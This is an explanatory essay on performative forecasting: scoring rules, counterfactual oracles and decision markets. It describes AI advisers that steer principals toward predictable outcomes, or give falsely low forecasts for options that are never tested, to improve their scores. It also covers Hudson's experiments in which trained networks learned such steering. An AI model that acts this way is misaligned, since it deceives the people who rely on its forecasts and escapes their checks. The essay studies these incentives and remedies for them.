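In the extreme case, some researchers worry that a very capable AI adviser would harm people to make the world more predictable. Hudson (2024) writes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." A score for accuracy does not penalize such harm, but the mathematics does not show that the harm is likely.

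### Changing the score

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues limit the error by using scoring rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the stated probability. Under these rules, the adviser always loses more by misreporting than it gains by steering, until its forecast and the actual probability almost agree. If the principal knows the maximum slope of f, it can choose a rule that makes the error as small as it likes. In the council example, one such rule would lead the adviser to forecast 61.7%, which would make approval 60.7% likely, an error of one percentage point.

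That rule gives the adviser far more reason to be accurate about some forecasts than others. A small misreport lowers its score nearly 800 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and that an AI system trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this flaw, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The adviser can also still choose among accurate forecasts. A rule whose stakes rise with the stated probability rewards the highest one, which in the bank-run example is the 90% chance of a run.

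The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. If the mayor asks whether traffic will speed up, slow down or stay the same, and knows only a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect what happens, no proper scoring rule can make the adviser's error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is weak, the error the mayor must tolerate is at least proportional to the strength of that influence.

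Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for conventional scoring rules and propose a different kind of score. The principal estimates the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produced, and scores only that gap rather than comparing the forecast with a single outcome. This removes the reward for making events predictable. A simple version for yes-or-no events uses two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast p. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has an expected value of (p − f(p))², which is the squared error without the outcome's unpredictability. In the council example, the honest forecast would have an expected loss of zero and the 80% forecast a loss of 0.014.

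A single yes-or-no outcome cannot provide an unbiased estimate of the squared error between a forecast and the event's true probability. For any given forecast, the average of a score based on one outcome changes linearly with that probability, but the squared error does not. A hospital that assigns the same risk to many similar patients could collect pairs of outcomes to make the estimate, but the mayor gets only one council vote.

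### Auditing the adviser

Principals often check an expert's reasoning as well as the result. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of investigators who subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an economic figure. In Chan's model, p is the chance of the event before anyone hears a forecast, and p̂ is the forecast the adviser announces. The further p̂ is from p, the more likely the adviser is to fail an audit and receive a penalty.

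Adding audits to a proper score reduces steering but does not end it. Chan considers two kinds of reaction to a forecast. In the first, the outcome drifts towards the forecast, as in the council example. In the second, a very confident forecast pulls the outcome back towards 50%, as might happen if a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. For both, Chan proves that no strictly proper rule makes it optimal to announce p unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, however large the penalty. This is again because a tiny misreport hardly raises the risk of failing an audit but brings a gain proportional to its size.

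Chan's formula for the Brier score shows how much auditing would help. Suppose the chance of failing an audit is the squared gap between p̂ and p. With no penalty for failing, the formula gives the 80% forecast in the council example. Lowering that forecast to 61% would require a penalty of 3.8, almost four times the worst possible Brier score.

Chan's solution is to pay the adviser a fixed amount, minus any audit penalty, instead of scoring the outcome. The adviser then does best by announcing p, and is in a similar position to a salaried official who can lose money or a job for falsifying a report. The scheme works only if the auditor can tell how far a forecast is from p. Chan accepts that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A fixed payment also gives the adviser little reason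 to find out what p is.

Even a perfect audit would reward the adviser for honestly reporting the chance as it stood before anyone read the forecast. Chan asks for that number, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues ask for a forecast that is still accurate after people have read it. In the council example both numbers are 60%. But if a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and voters react in Chan's second way, publishing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. The adviser then passes the audit with a forecast that is about 26 points too high.

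### Whether an AI system would learn to steer

The results so far assume an adviser that chooses the forecast with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. A human expert can reason about that influence. Firms may also have motives besides the score. Fybish and Susnjak note that a company with enough influence can use its predictive models to steer people towards outcomes that profit it more. Whether an AI system takes its influence into account depends on how developers train it.

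Hudson describes several ways an AI system could come to steer outcomes without anyone intending it. The system may compare possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Developers may also train many versions of a system and keep those with the best scores, or customers may buy from whichever company has the best record, and in both cases versions that happen to steer will tend to survive. A system that learned from historical data, where steering is impossible, may generalise to steering once its forecasts can change events. Finally, steering could arise in powerful systems that developers may one day build with methods other than today's gradual adjustment of a model's parameters.

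Selection would need a lot of data to reward the modest steering in the council example. The average scores for forecasting 60% and 80% differ by only 0.008, and scores vary far more than that from vote to vote. It would take about 5,500 votes under each forecast for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A search doesn't need this data, because a system with a good model of the councillors can work out the advantage before the first vote.

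Treutlein and Hudson make the main argument that ordinary training would not produce steering. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes its parameters in the direction that would reduce the loss. Once the outcome of a forecast is known, the calculation treats that outcome as a fixed number. The update therefore moves the model towards forecasts that would have scored better given what happened, without accounting for how another forecast might have changed the outcome. Researchers call this a stop-gradient, because it blocks optimisation through the forecast's effects.

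In the council example, the slope of the expected loss with the stop-gradient is 2(p − f(p)). It is zero at 60%, so training does not move an accurate forecast. At 80% it is 0.24, so training lowers the forecast. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is 0.4(p − 0.8), which is zero at 80%, so training moves an honest adviser's forecast up from 60%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that training with a stop-gradient settles on an accurate forecast if it starts close enough, the steps are small and the slope of f there is below 1. This holds even if the slope of f is steeply negative, when full retraining on each new round of data would make the forecast swing further and further from the accurate one.

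They also show how easily developers could remove the protection. One common method in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, tries out different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. If outcomes respond to the forecasts during training, this method rewards the 80% forecast. A method that learns the average score of each possible forecast and picks the best does the same. A developer who uses ordinary gradient descent but chooses among training set-ups by their total score could bring steering back without noticing. This problem doesn't arise while a system trains only on past events, because no forecast can change them.

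Such training does not determine how the system will behave in use. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein point out that historical data contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome, so a system that takes account of its influence can fit the data as well as one that ignores it. They think it plausible that many training procedures produce systems that optimize only the current forecast and not later ones. But they think a system is unlikely to ignore all the consequences of its forecasts by default, and they do not know how to train one that does. Training on historical data is therefore a reason to expect less steering, but not a guarantee. Even a system that ignores its influence may settle on any accurate forecast, including the one that causes a bank run.

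Hudson has tested some of this in small neural networks. The networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated principal tended to choose actions whose forecasts looked good. When training took account of the forecasts' effect on the choice, the networks became very accurate about the actions the principal took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more a network's score gained from keeping the principal from choosing it, which reinforced the steering. Steering diminished when Hudson took networks that had learned it and blocked optimisation through the principal's choice, though training networks to compete against each other reduced it faster. Hudson deliberately allowed optimisation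 through the principal's choice in these networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

A limited search found no similar tests from 2025 or 2026 on language models. The nearest work, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), concerns language-model systems whose updates change the data they will later train on. It develops statistical methods for the models produced during this process and the equilibrium they approach, but does not test whether a language model trained for accuracy learns to influence what it forecasts. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on a made-up council's votes, which would depend on the model's forecasts as in the example above, and checking whether it ends up forecasting 60% or 80%.

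### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the influence instead of the incentive. Their adviser is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Every so often, at random, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. On all other occasions the oracle receives a reward of zero and its turn ends before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

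R = I × S

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, and then the answer cannot change the outcome. Its best policy is to state what it expects to happen if the answer stays hidden. Because it does not know in advance which answers people will see, it has to answer every question in this way.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design as ordinary machine learning. The hidden answers are the training data, and the developer randomly chooses which questions to train on only after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict this choice, it cannot tell the training questions from the ones people rely on. This addresses the weakness of historical data, which a system might be able to distinguish from live questions.

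A drawback of the oracle is that it describes a world in which nobody read its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to forecast 6. Once investors and customers saw that forecast, the company made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true even with people reading it. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the ones people read.

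The mayor would have the same difficulty with her traffic forecast. An oracle of this kind would give her 0.50, the chance without advice, and her reaction would again raise the chance to 0.65. The 0.50 is still correct and useful if she wants a warning about what will happen if she carries on as before. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that people can prevent from coming true. It proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model world that the system uses for planning.

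Hiding an answer also takes more discipline than it seems. A principal who needs advice will be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world shaped by the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Hiding one forecast leaves the other public, so each oracle has to allow for the other's influence, and together they may arrive at the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that hiding answers was meant to prevent.

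The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, which limits the oracle to a short list of permitted answers, would not help the mayor either. It is meant to stop an oracle from sending a long, manipulative message, but a single number is enough to sway a council vote. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this design works worst on questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

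For questions about a particular option, hiding the answer may leave no outcome to score it against. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone still tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, a mayor who asks how a congestion charge would affect traffic would sometimes have to introduce the charge without seeing the forecast. If she introduced it only after reading a favourable forecast, the hidden ones could never be scored.

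## Forecasts about options that are never taken

In the epidemic example, no forecast of infections could be accurate, because policymakers imposed social distancing whenever the forecast was above 0.5. Boeken and colleagues show that accurate forecasts become possible if the policymakers ask for a separate one under each option. The adviser forecasts with certainty that infections will spread without distancing and will not spread with it. In response, the policymakers choose distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast. If they had ignored the advice and done nothing, the other forecast would have come true.

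The policymakers' reaction determines which forecast applies, but it has no effect on whether either one is right. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if its probability under each option is the same whatever the adviser has said:

P(outcome | option, forecast) = P(outcome | option)

The right-hand side is then the only fully accurate conditional forecast. This makes the job easier for the mayor's adviser, who can arrive at 0.7 with the charge and 0.2 without it by studying traffic, without knowing how the mayor reacts to forecasts.

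### When the options leave something out

Suppose an adviser knows which things influence which, but not how. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the listed options account for every link between the forecast and the outcome. If the options leave out a link, there is always some possible world in which any forecast makes itself wrong. For example, drivers might respond directly to the forecast for the congestion charge. If the adviser says the charge is certain to speed up traffic, so many extra people drive that it doesn't. If the adviser says anything else, those extra people stay at home and traffic does speed up. Real drivers are unlikely to behave this way, and an accurate forecast may well exist, but to find it the adviser again has to work out how people will react.

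The missing link can also be something the principal knows. Suppose the mayor has heard that a ring road may open next year, and the adviser has not. She introduces the charge after a very favorable forecast whether or not the road will open, but after a lukewarm one only if she knows it will. A charge that follows a lukewarm forecast therefore always comes with a new road, which speeds up traffic by itself. The chance of faster traffic given a charge then depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects traffic only through her decision.

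A loosely described option causes the same trouble. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about lunch at several nearby restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecast that they will not enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which affects how much they enjoy it. "A congestion charge" is similarly vague if the mayor has not settled the price. Suppose that a €5 charge would give a 0.5 chance of faster traffic and a €10 charge a 0.8 chance, and that she will set the higher price if the forecast for "a charge" is below 0.65. No forecast for "a charge" is then accurate, because any forecast below 0.65 makes the chance 0.8 and any other forecast makes it 0.5. If she asks about each price separately, the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 are both accurate and remain so after she hears them.

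Defining the options more precisely reduces the feedback but leaves more of the advice untested. A mayor who compares two options will see half of her adviser's forecasts resolve, but only one in twenty if she compares twenty combinations of price, area and opening hours.

### A lie that never resolves

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a television network that wants an adviser to estimate its chance of reaching ten million viewers if it airs show X, and its chance if it airs show Y. Only one show can fill the slot, so the network can score only one of the two forecasts. This matters more because the network wants to use the forecasts to choose the show. If it had already chosen by some other means, the adviser would have every reason to be honest about the show that airs, and no reason to be honest or dishonest about the other.

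Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that an adviser can have a reason to lie when only the forecast for the chosen option is scored. Suppose option A would succeed with probability 50% and option B with probability 25%. The principal does not know this and takes whichever option has the better forecast. If the adviser is honest, she takes A, and the adviser's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser says 20% for A and 25% for B, she takes B, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The adviser therefore gains by talking her out of the better option. The logarithmic score gives the same incentive, with an expected loss of 0.69 for honesty and 0.56 for the lie.

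The adviser in the council vote also gained by steering, but it had to publish a forecast that was 12 percentage points too high, and the error counted against its score. Here the forecast for B is exactly right, and the false forecast is about A, which nobody tries, so its error is never scored.

The temptation depends on which option is easier to predict. If the better option succeeds with probability a and the worse one with probability b, the adviser's expected gain from steering the principal to the worse one is

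a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b)

This is positive whenever a and b add up to less than 1. An adviser comparing two likely successes, such as 90% and 70%, scores best by telling the truth, because the better option is also the more predictable one. Misreporting can improve the adviser's score when success is doubtful even under the better option, or when the worse option is almost sure to fail. The mayor's chances of faster traffic are 0.7 with the charge and 0.2 without it, which add up to 0.9. Her adviser expects to lose 0.21 if she introduces the charge and 0.16 if she does not, and so would do best to put the chance with the charge below 0.2, so that she decides against it.

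Hudson considers an intensive care unit and a type of patient whose chance of dying is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. Suppose the unit asks for a single forecast and gives extra care to anyone whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that patients don't get extra care, and 90% of them die. If the unit instead asks for a forecast under each option, an honest adviser will say 90% and 20%, the patients will get extra care, and the expected Brier score will be 0.16. But an adviser who says 90% with ordinary care and 95% with extra care will get a better expected score of 0.09 (lower is better), because the unit will choose ordinary care and 90% of the patients will die, as forecast. Ordinary scoring therefore gives the adviser no reason to supply accurate conditional forecasts.

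### A hundred decisions

Even a long record might not expose such an adviser. Suppose the principal faces 100 decisions like the one between A and B and follows the same adviser each time.

| | Honest adviser | Steering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A-type options | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for B-type options | 25% | 25% |
| Option taken each time | A | B |
| Successes the forecasts imply | 50 | 25 |
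| Successes expected | 50 | 25 |
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The steering adviser gave a 25% chance of success to a hundred options that the principal went on to take, and about 25 of them succeeded, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The principal has no reason to complain about the results either, since the adviser told her that 25% was the best she could hope for. She has lost about 25 successes, but she can't discover this from her records, because every 20% forecast was about an option she rejected and so was never tested.

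If she compares the two advisers' raw scores, she will prefer the one who misled her. A skill score that uses the overall success rate as its reference would give both advisers zero, since neither did better than a constant forecast at that rate. That removes the misleading adviser's apparent advantage but doesn't reveal the lie.

Customers who choose advisers by their records would also soon favour the adviser who steers. The gap between the average scores reaches twice its standard error after about 50 decisions, compared with about 5,500 votes in the council example.

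### What a scoring rule cannot do

Othman and Sandholm proved that switching to another symmetric scoring rule does not solve this problem when a principal consults one adviser and always takes the option with the best forecast. No such rule can make honesty the adviser's best policy and also strictly reward accuracy about the option that the principal takes. A rule is symmetric if the score does not depend on which outcomes the principal wants. For example, a forecast of 30% for an event that happens earns the same score whether the event is a success or a failure.

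Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no and the rule strictly rewards accuracy about the option taken. An honest adviser's expected loss is then a strictly concave function of the chance of success, so its graph is shaped like an arch. By symmetry, the loss is the same at 25% and 75%, so it must be higher at 50%. A principal choosing between options with a 50% and a 25% chance of success wants the 50% option, but her adviser expects to score worse on it.

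This argument assumes that the principal cannot penalise the false forecast about A. Chen and Kash prove that, under any proper rule, the adviser's expected score cannot depend on what it says about options that will not be taken. Suppose two advisers agree that B has a 25% chance, but one thinks A has a 10% chance and the other thinks 20%. The principal will take B on either's advice, so only B's result can affect their scores. Because they agree about B, both advisers expect the same score from any given report. If one of their two reports had a better expected score, the adviser who believed the other would do better by copying it than by reporting honestly, so the rule would not be proper.

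A principal who always makes a definite choice based on the forecasts can therefore never strictly reward accuracy about the options she rejects, even with an asymmetric score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that she would have to give every option some chance of being chosen. With a definite choice, she can achieve at most what Othman and Sandholm called quasi-strict properness, which means that the adviser must be honest about the option taken to get the best expected score, but can report anything about the others that leaves the choice unchanged. Chen and Kash revised this definition to allow for ties. If both options have a 50% chance and the adviser reports 40% for one of them, the principal takes the other and the adviser loses nothing.

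The theorem on symmetric scores assumes that the adviser cares only about its score and knows how the principal will choose, which may not hold in practice. A civil servant who wants traffic to improve, for example, has a reason to be honest apart from the score. The theorem also does not rule out repairs that use several competing advisers, introduce some chance into the choice, or reward the adviser for success as well as accuracy. Rewarding success requires the principal to specify how much she values each outcome. That is easy for a television network counting viewers, but Hudson points out that it is famously hard for someone trying to specify everything a powerful AI system should care about.

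### When the tested forecast is wrong too

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two standards for conditional forecasts. A forecast is observationally correct if it gives the right probability for every option the principal might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it does so for every option she will not take. The steering adviser meets the first standard but fails the second. In their example, a forecaster finds traffic jams on Route A hard to predict, so he announces a terrible jam there. All the drivers take Route B, where traffic is easy to predict. The forecast for Route B is correct, and the forecast for Route A is never tested because nobody drives there.

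So far, the principal could at least trust the forecast for the option she takes. An adviser who wants her to take B can forecast B honestly and give A a falsely low forecast. This depends on her taking whichever option has the best forecast, and people often choose in other ways.

Suppose the mayor wants to meet a traffic target but would prefer to build a tram line. She will build it if it has at least a 30% chance of meeting the target, and will otherwise introduce the congestion charge. The tram has a 10% chance and the charge a 50% chance. If the adviser reports this honestly, she introduces the charge, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser puts the tram at 30%, she builds it, and the adviser's expected score is a better 0.13. Misreporting adds 0.04 to the score, but an honest forecast for the tram would have an expected score of only 0.09, because an event with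 a 10% chance is more predictable than one with a 50% chance. The adviser's best policy is now to misreport the option that the mayor takes.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result covers any scoring rule under which a somewhat wrong forecast of a predictable event can score better than an honest forecast of an unpredictable one. The Brier score is such a rule, as the tram example shows. For every rule like this, there is some way of choosing between options that lets a forecaster score better by being wrong about an option the principal takes, even if the outcome under each option does not depend on the forecast.

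Occasional random choices do not by themselves remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the mayor follows her rule nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.234, while the exaggerated tram forecast has a better one, 0.142. Random choices help only if the score also accounts for how likely she was to choose each option.

The result means that nobody can recommend a conventional scoring rule as safe without knowing how the principal will use the forecasts, though it doesn't show that every principal will be misled this way. The exaggeration is also easier to catch than the lie about A. In a hundred decisions like the mayor's, events forecast at 30% would happen only about ten times, and a calibration check would show the discrepancy.

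### Honest mistakes that nobody discovers

An adviser can do the same damage without meaning to mislead. Suppose it believes that A has a 20% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. It reports 20% for A and 25% for B, and the principal takes B. After a hundred such decisions, its record is identical to the steering adviser's, and the principal has lost the same 25 successes. She cannot tell from the record whether the adviser deceived her, and the adviser cannot learn from it that its estimate for A was wrong.

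Overestimates, by contrast, tend to be discovered. If the adviser thinks A has an 80% chance of success, the principal takes A and sees it succeed about half the time, and the adviser lowers its forecast. She keeps taking A, since 50% is still better than 25%. Because the principal tries overrated options but not underrated ones, honest advisers gradually correct their excessive optimism but keep some of their excessive pessimism.

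A run of bad luck can make an accurate forecast permanently wrong. Suppose an adviser starts with the correct figure of 50% for A, but gives it only the weight of one success in two attempts, and updates it after each new attempt. If the first three attempts fail, the estimate falls to one success in five, or 20%. The principal then switches to B and never tries A again. The chance of three failures in a row is one in eight, and less abrupt runs of bad luck can have the same effect later. The intensive care rule that denied lung support to patients with poor forecasts had the same weakness, because the hospital stopped seeing the cases that could have corrected those forecasts.

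An honest adviser may even look less reliable than the adviser that lied about A, whose record is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two options each have a 50% chance of success, and the honest adviser's estimate of each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, with independent errors. Its estimates are right on average, but the principal takes the option with the higher forecast, and at least one forecast is 60% three times out of four. The forecasts for the options she takes therefore average 55%, while only 50% of those options succeed. The adviser seems overconfident because she takes overrated options more often than underrated ones.

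The difference between lying and being mistaken is less clear for a trained AI system. Hudson trained small neural networks in a way that took account of the principal's choice, and their forecasts for avoided actions got worse even though the simulated principal gave every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson's explanation is that training also discouraged a network from correcting a forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to choose an action on which the network scored badly. The errors could therefore persist without anyone planning them.

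Many errors about rejected options are harmless. If the adviser gives a 10% chance of success to an option that really has 30%, and the principal takes one with a 50% chance, she has still made the right choice. The error matters only if it changes her decision or if she uses the forecast for something else. Hudson describes a case where developers would use forecasts to train an AI system to propose actions. They can carry out only one action at a time, so they judge the rest by their forecast outcomes. If the forecasts favour predictable actions, the system will learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of the ones the developers want.

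## Decision markets and the effect of cancelled bets

A lone adviser can use a false forecast to talk a principal out of the better option because nobody else has a reason to contradict it. In a decision market, anyone who thinks a forecast is wrong can try to make money by betting against it. The economist Robin Hanson described such markets in 1999. He later proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters decide what they want and the government uses betting markets to identify the policies most likely to achieve it.

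The principal opens one market for each option and compares the prices. Once she has chosen, the exchange cancels bets on the other options and refunds the money. Forecasts about those options still never resolve, and the prospect of a refund changes what traders are willing to pay.

### Keeping or dismissing a chief executive

In Hanson's best-known example, a company's board is deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive and wants to know what the company's shares will be worth in each case. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build the bets out of ordinary money. The exchange splits a dollar into two claims that each pay a dollar, one if the board dismisses the chief executive and the other if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the pair is always worth a dollar and the exchange takes no risk. It can split a share in the same way.

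In one market, traders exchange shares for dollars, and both count only if the board dismisses the chief executive. If a share costs $106 there, the market's estimate of its value after a dismissal is $106. In the other market, the shares and dollars count only if the chief executive stays. If the price there is $102, the board dismisses the chief executive, either because it promised to follow the higher price or because it took the prices as advice.

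The claims in the second market are now worthless, but a trader who spent $102 there still has the other half of each dollar, which pays in full. The trader gets $102 back, just as if the exchange had cancelled the bet.

### What traders price when they expect a refund

Suppose a trader pays M for a share that counts only after a dismissal, and let V be the share's later value. If the chief executive stays, the trader gets M back and gains nothing. So

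Expected gain = P(dismissal) × (average V given dismissal − M)

The trader breaks even when M equals the average V given dismissal, however likely a dismissal is. This average covers only the cases in which the board dismisses the chief executive, and those cases may be unusual. The board needs to know the value that a dismissal would cause, and the gap between that value and the average is called decision selection bias.

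For example, suppose the company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and only the board knows which. A dismissal would add $5 to the value of a share either way. The board dismisses the chief executive 80% of the time if the company is in trouble and 20% of the time if it is sound.

| | Sound company | Company in trouble | True average | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after a dismissal | $125 | $85 | $105 | $93 |
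| Value if the chief executive stays | $120 | $80 | $100 | $112 |

Four out of five dismissals happen at a company in trouble, so the price after a dismissal is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 125 = $93. The price if the chief executive stays is $19 higher, although a dismissal would add $5. The traders haven't made a mistake, because anyone who paid the true average of $105 would lose an average of $12 when the bet wasn't cancelled.

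Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999. His Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with an oval of equally likely pairs of share values, one value if the company keeps its chief executive and one if it dismisses them. The traders know only the oval, while the board knows the exact pair. At the centre of the oval, the share value is higher with dismissal, but the market prices are higher for keeping the chief executive. Hanson designed this as a worst case, and he draws other ovals to argue that such reversals are rare. A reader objected that nobody could know the exact pair, since a company sees only one of the two values. Hanson agreed that the model "assumes more knowledge than is plausible". The ovals show that a reversal needs particular conditions, but not how often those conditions hold for real boards.

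A hidden motive can have the same effect as hidden knowledge. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines that a billionaire has just bought the company and is rumoured to hate the chief executive enough to ruin the business out of spite. Dismissing the chief executive would suggest that the rumours are true, so traders would pay less for shares after a dismissal, even if the chief executive is terrible. If the company asked for bets on the share price in two years, given a dismissal within the next month, a later fall in the share price couldn't have caused the dismissal, but the billionaire's motive would still distort the prices.

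The pseudonymous writer Dynomight also describes a real market from 2022. It priced the chance of a nuclear launch in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and related markets implied about 5% if it did not. Bettors may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to nuclear war, and they may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would take other dangerous steps. The prices fit both explanations, but only the first is a reason against a no-fly zone.

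AI advisers can make the same mistake without a market. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes a conditional forecast by the AI model Opus 5 as worse than useless to a decision-maker, because it relied mainly on a correlation and a user might not notice this.

### The two-coin market

The board's private knowledge causes the bias in the chief executive example, but the bias can persist even if the board simply follows the prices. Dynomight published a thought experiment to show this in June 2025, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned it into a real market that ran until July.

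Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A day before trading ended, Bailey would reveal which kind B was. He would then flip whichever coin had the higher price, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it landed heads, and cancel the bets on the other one. Before the reveal, A is one percentage point more likely than B to land heads.

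Suppose a trader pays M for a contract on B. If B is all heads, its price will rise after the reveal, Bailey will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B is all tails, its price should collapse and the trader should get a refund. Let c be the chance that this happens if B is all tails. With probability 1 − c, Bailey flips B anyway and the contract pays nothing. The break-even price is then

M = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × c × M

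M = 0.59/(1 − 0.41c)

| Chance of a refund if B is all tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 4% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A refund chance of just over 4% is enough to put B above A. In Bailey's market, B rose to about $0.90, which implies a refund chance of about 84%. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, another user opened side markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

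The result supports the argument, but it comes from one informal market with no real money at stake. The figure of 84% assumes that traders paid exactly the break-even price, but some may have been testing the idea or following the crowd. B turned out to be all heads, so nobody saw whether its price would have collapsed if it had been all tails.

The inflated price also need not have led to a bad decision, because everyone knew which kind of coin B was by the time trading ended. Flipping B if it is all heads and A otherwise gives an 84% chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60), much better than the 60% from always flipping A. Only someone who acted on the prices before the reveal would have been misled.

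The newsletter article argues that the experiment is artificial because the odds were known exactly, the truth was due to come out before the market closed, and the market's prices determined the choice. Real policies rarely come with exact odds or a set time when the truth comes out, but the bias doesn't depend on exact odds. Traders only need to expect that someone will learn more about an option and that bad news will lead to a refund.

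### Whether another payout rule would help

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts would fix the problem as long as bets on rejected options are cancelled. Suppose an organiser flips a coin only if its final price is at least $0.50, and otherwise refunds everyone. Two traders agree that there is a 50% chance of the price reaching that level, and that the coin would then have a 70% chance of heads. If the price is lower, one trader thinks the chance of heads would be 40% and the other thinks 10%. Overall, one gives heads a 55% chance and the other gives it 40%. But they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back, so every bet is worth the same to both of them, and no payout formula can make them bid differently. The proof uses the same kind of argument that Chen and Kash applied to a single adviser.

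This proof covers a single market in which traders get a full refund if the price is below a fixed level. A reader of Dynomight's objected that a principal with two markets only needs the better option to have the higher price, even if both prices are wrong. Dynomight replied with the example of the two coins, in which the worse coin has the higher price.

The commenter So8res replied that this reasoning stops working for an option that is about to win. Suppose doctors use a market to choose a cancer treatment, and amputating the left leg is best only if tests give a particular result, which has a 1% chance. Before the tests, a trader can safely overpay for contracts on amputation because the exchange will almost certainly refund them. But if the price rises so high that the doctors might amputate without good reason, the trader should sell. Prices for unlikely options would be unreliable,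 but the option with the highest price could still be the best. Dynomight accepted that someone who knew they were placing the last bet would have a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would wait until the last second to bet.

So8res's argument works if no further information can arrive once an option has the highest price. Dynomight later changed the coin game so that it could still arrive. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market settles, on a 2 the organiser reveals B's type, and on any other number nothing happens. The settlement and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so someone who buys B has a 50% chance of a refund if B is all tails. B's break-even price is therefore $0.74. If the settlement comes first, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

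With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. Under the same rules, a trick coin with a 45% chance of being all heads would trade at $0.62, and the organiser could flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Traders would make no profit on average by selling at $0.62, because that price already accounts for the risk that the organiser flips the coin without knowing its type.

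### Price, information, decision

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both coin games produce prices too biased to take at face value. He attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set the price and that the principal then uses to decide. If nothing relevant comes out between the price and the decision, and the principal knows nothing that the traders don't, the choice carries no new information about the outcome. Hanson thinks organisations can usually arrange these conditions.

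One way is to let people with inside knowledge trade. In the chief executive example, directors who know that the company is in trouble could sell in both markets until the prices fell to $85 with a dismissal and $80 without one. If the company is sound, they could buy until the prices reached $125 and $120. In both cases the price would be $5 higher with a dismissal, which is the true effect of dismissal. But the directors would then have bet on their own decision, and could choose whichever option made their bets pay. They would also have to be willing to reveal what they know, and a billionaire who planned to ruin the company would be unlikely to reveal the plan by betting on its collapse.

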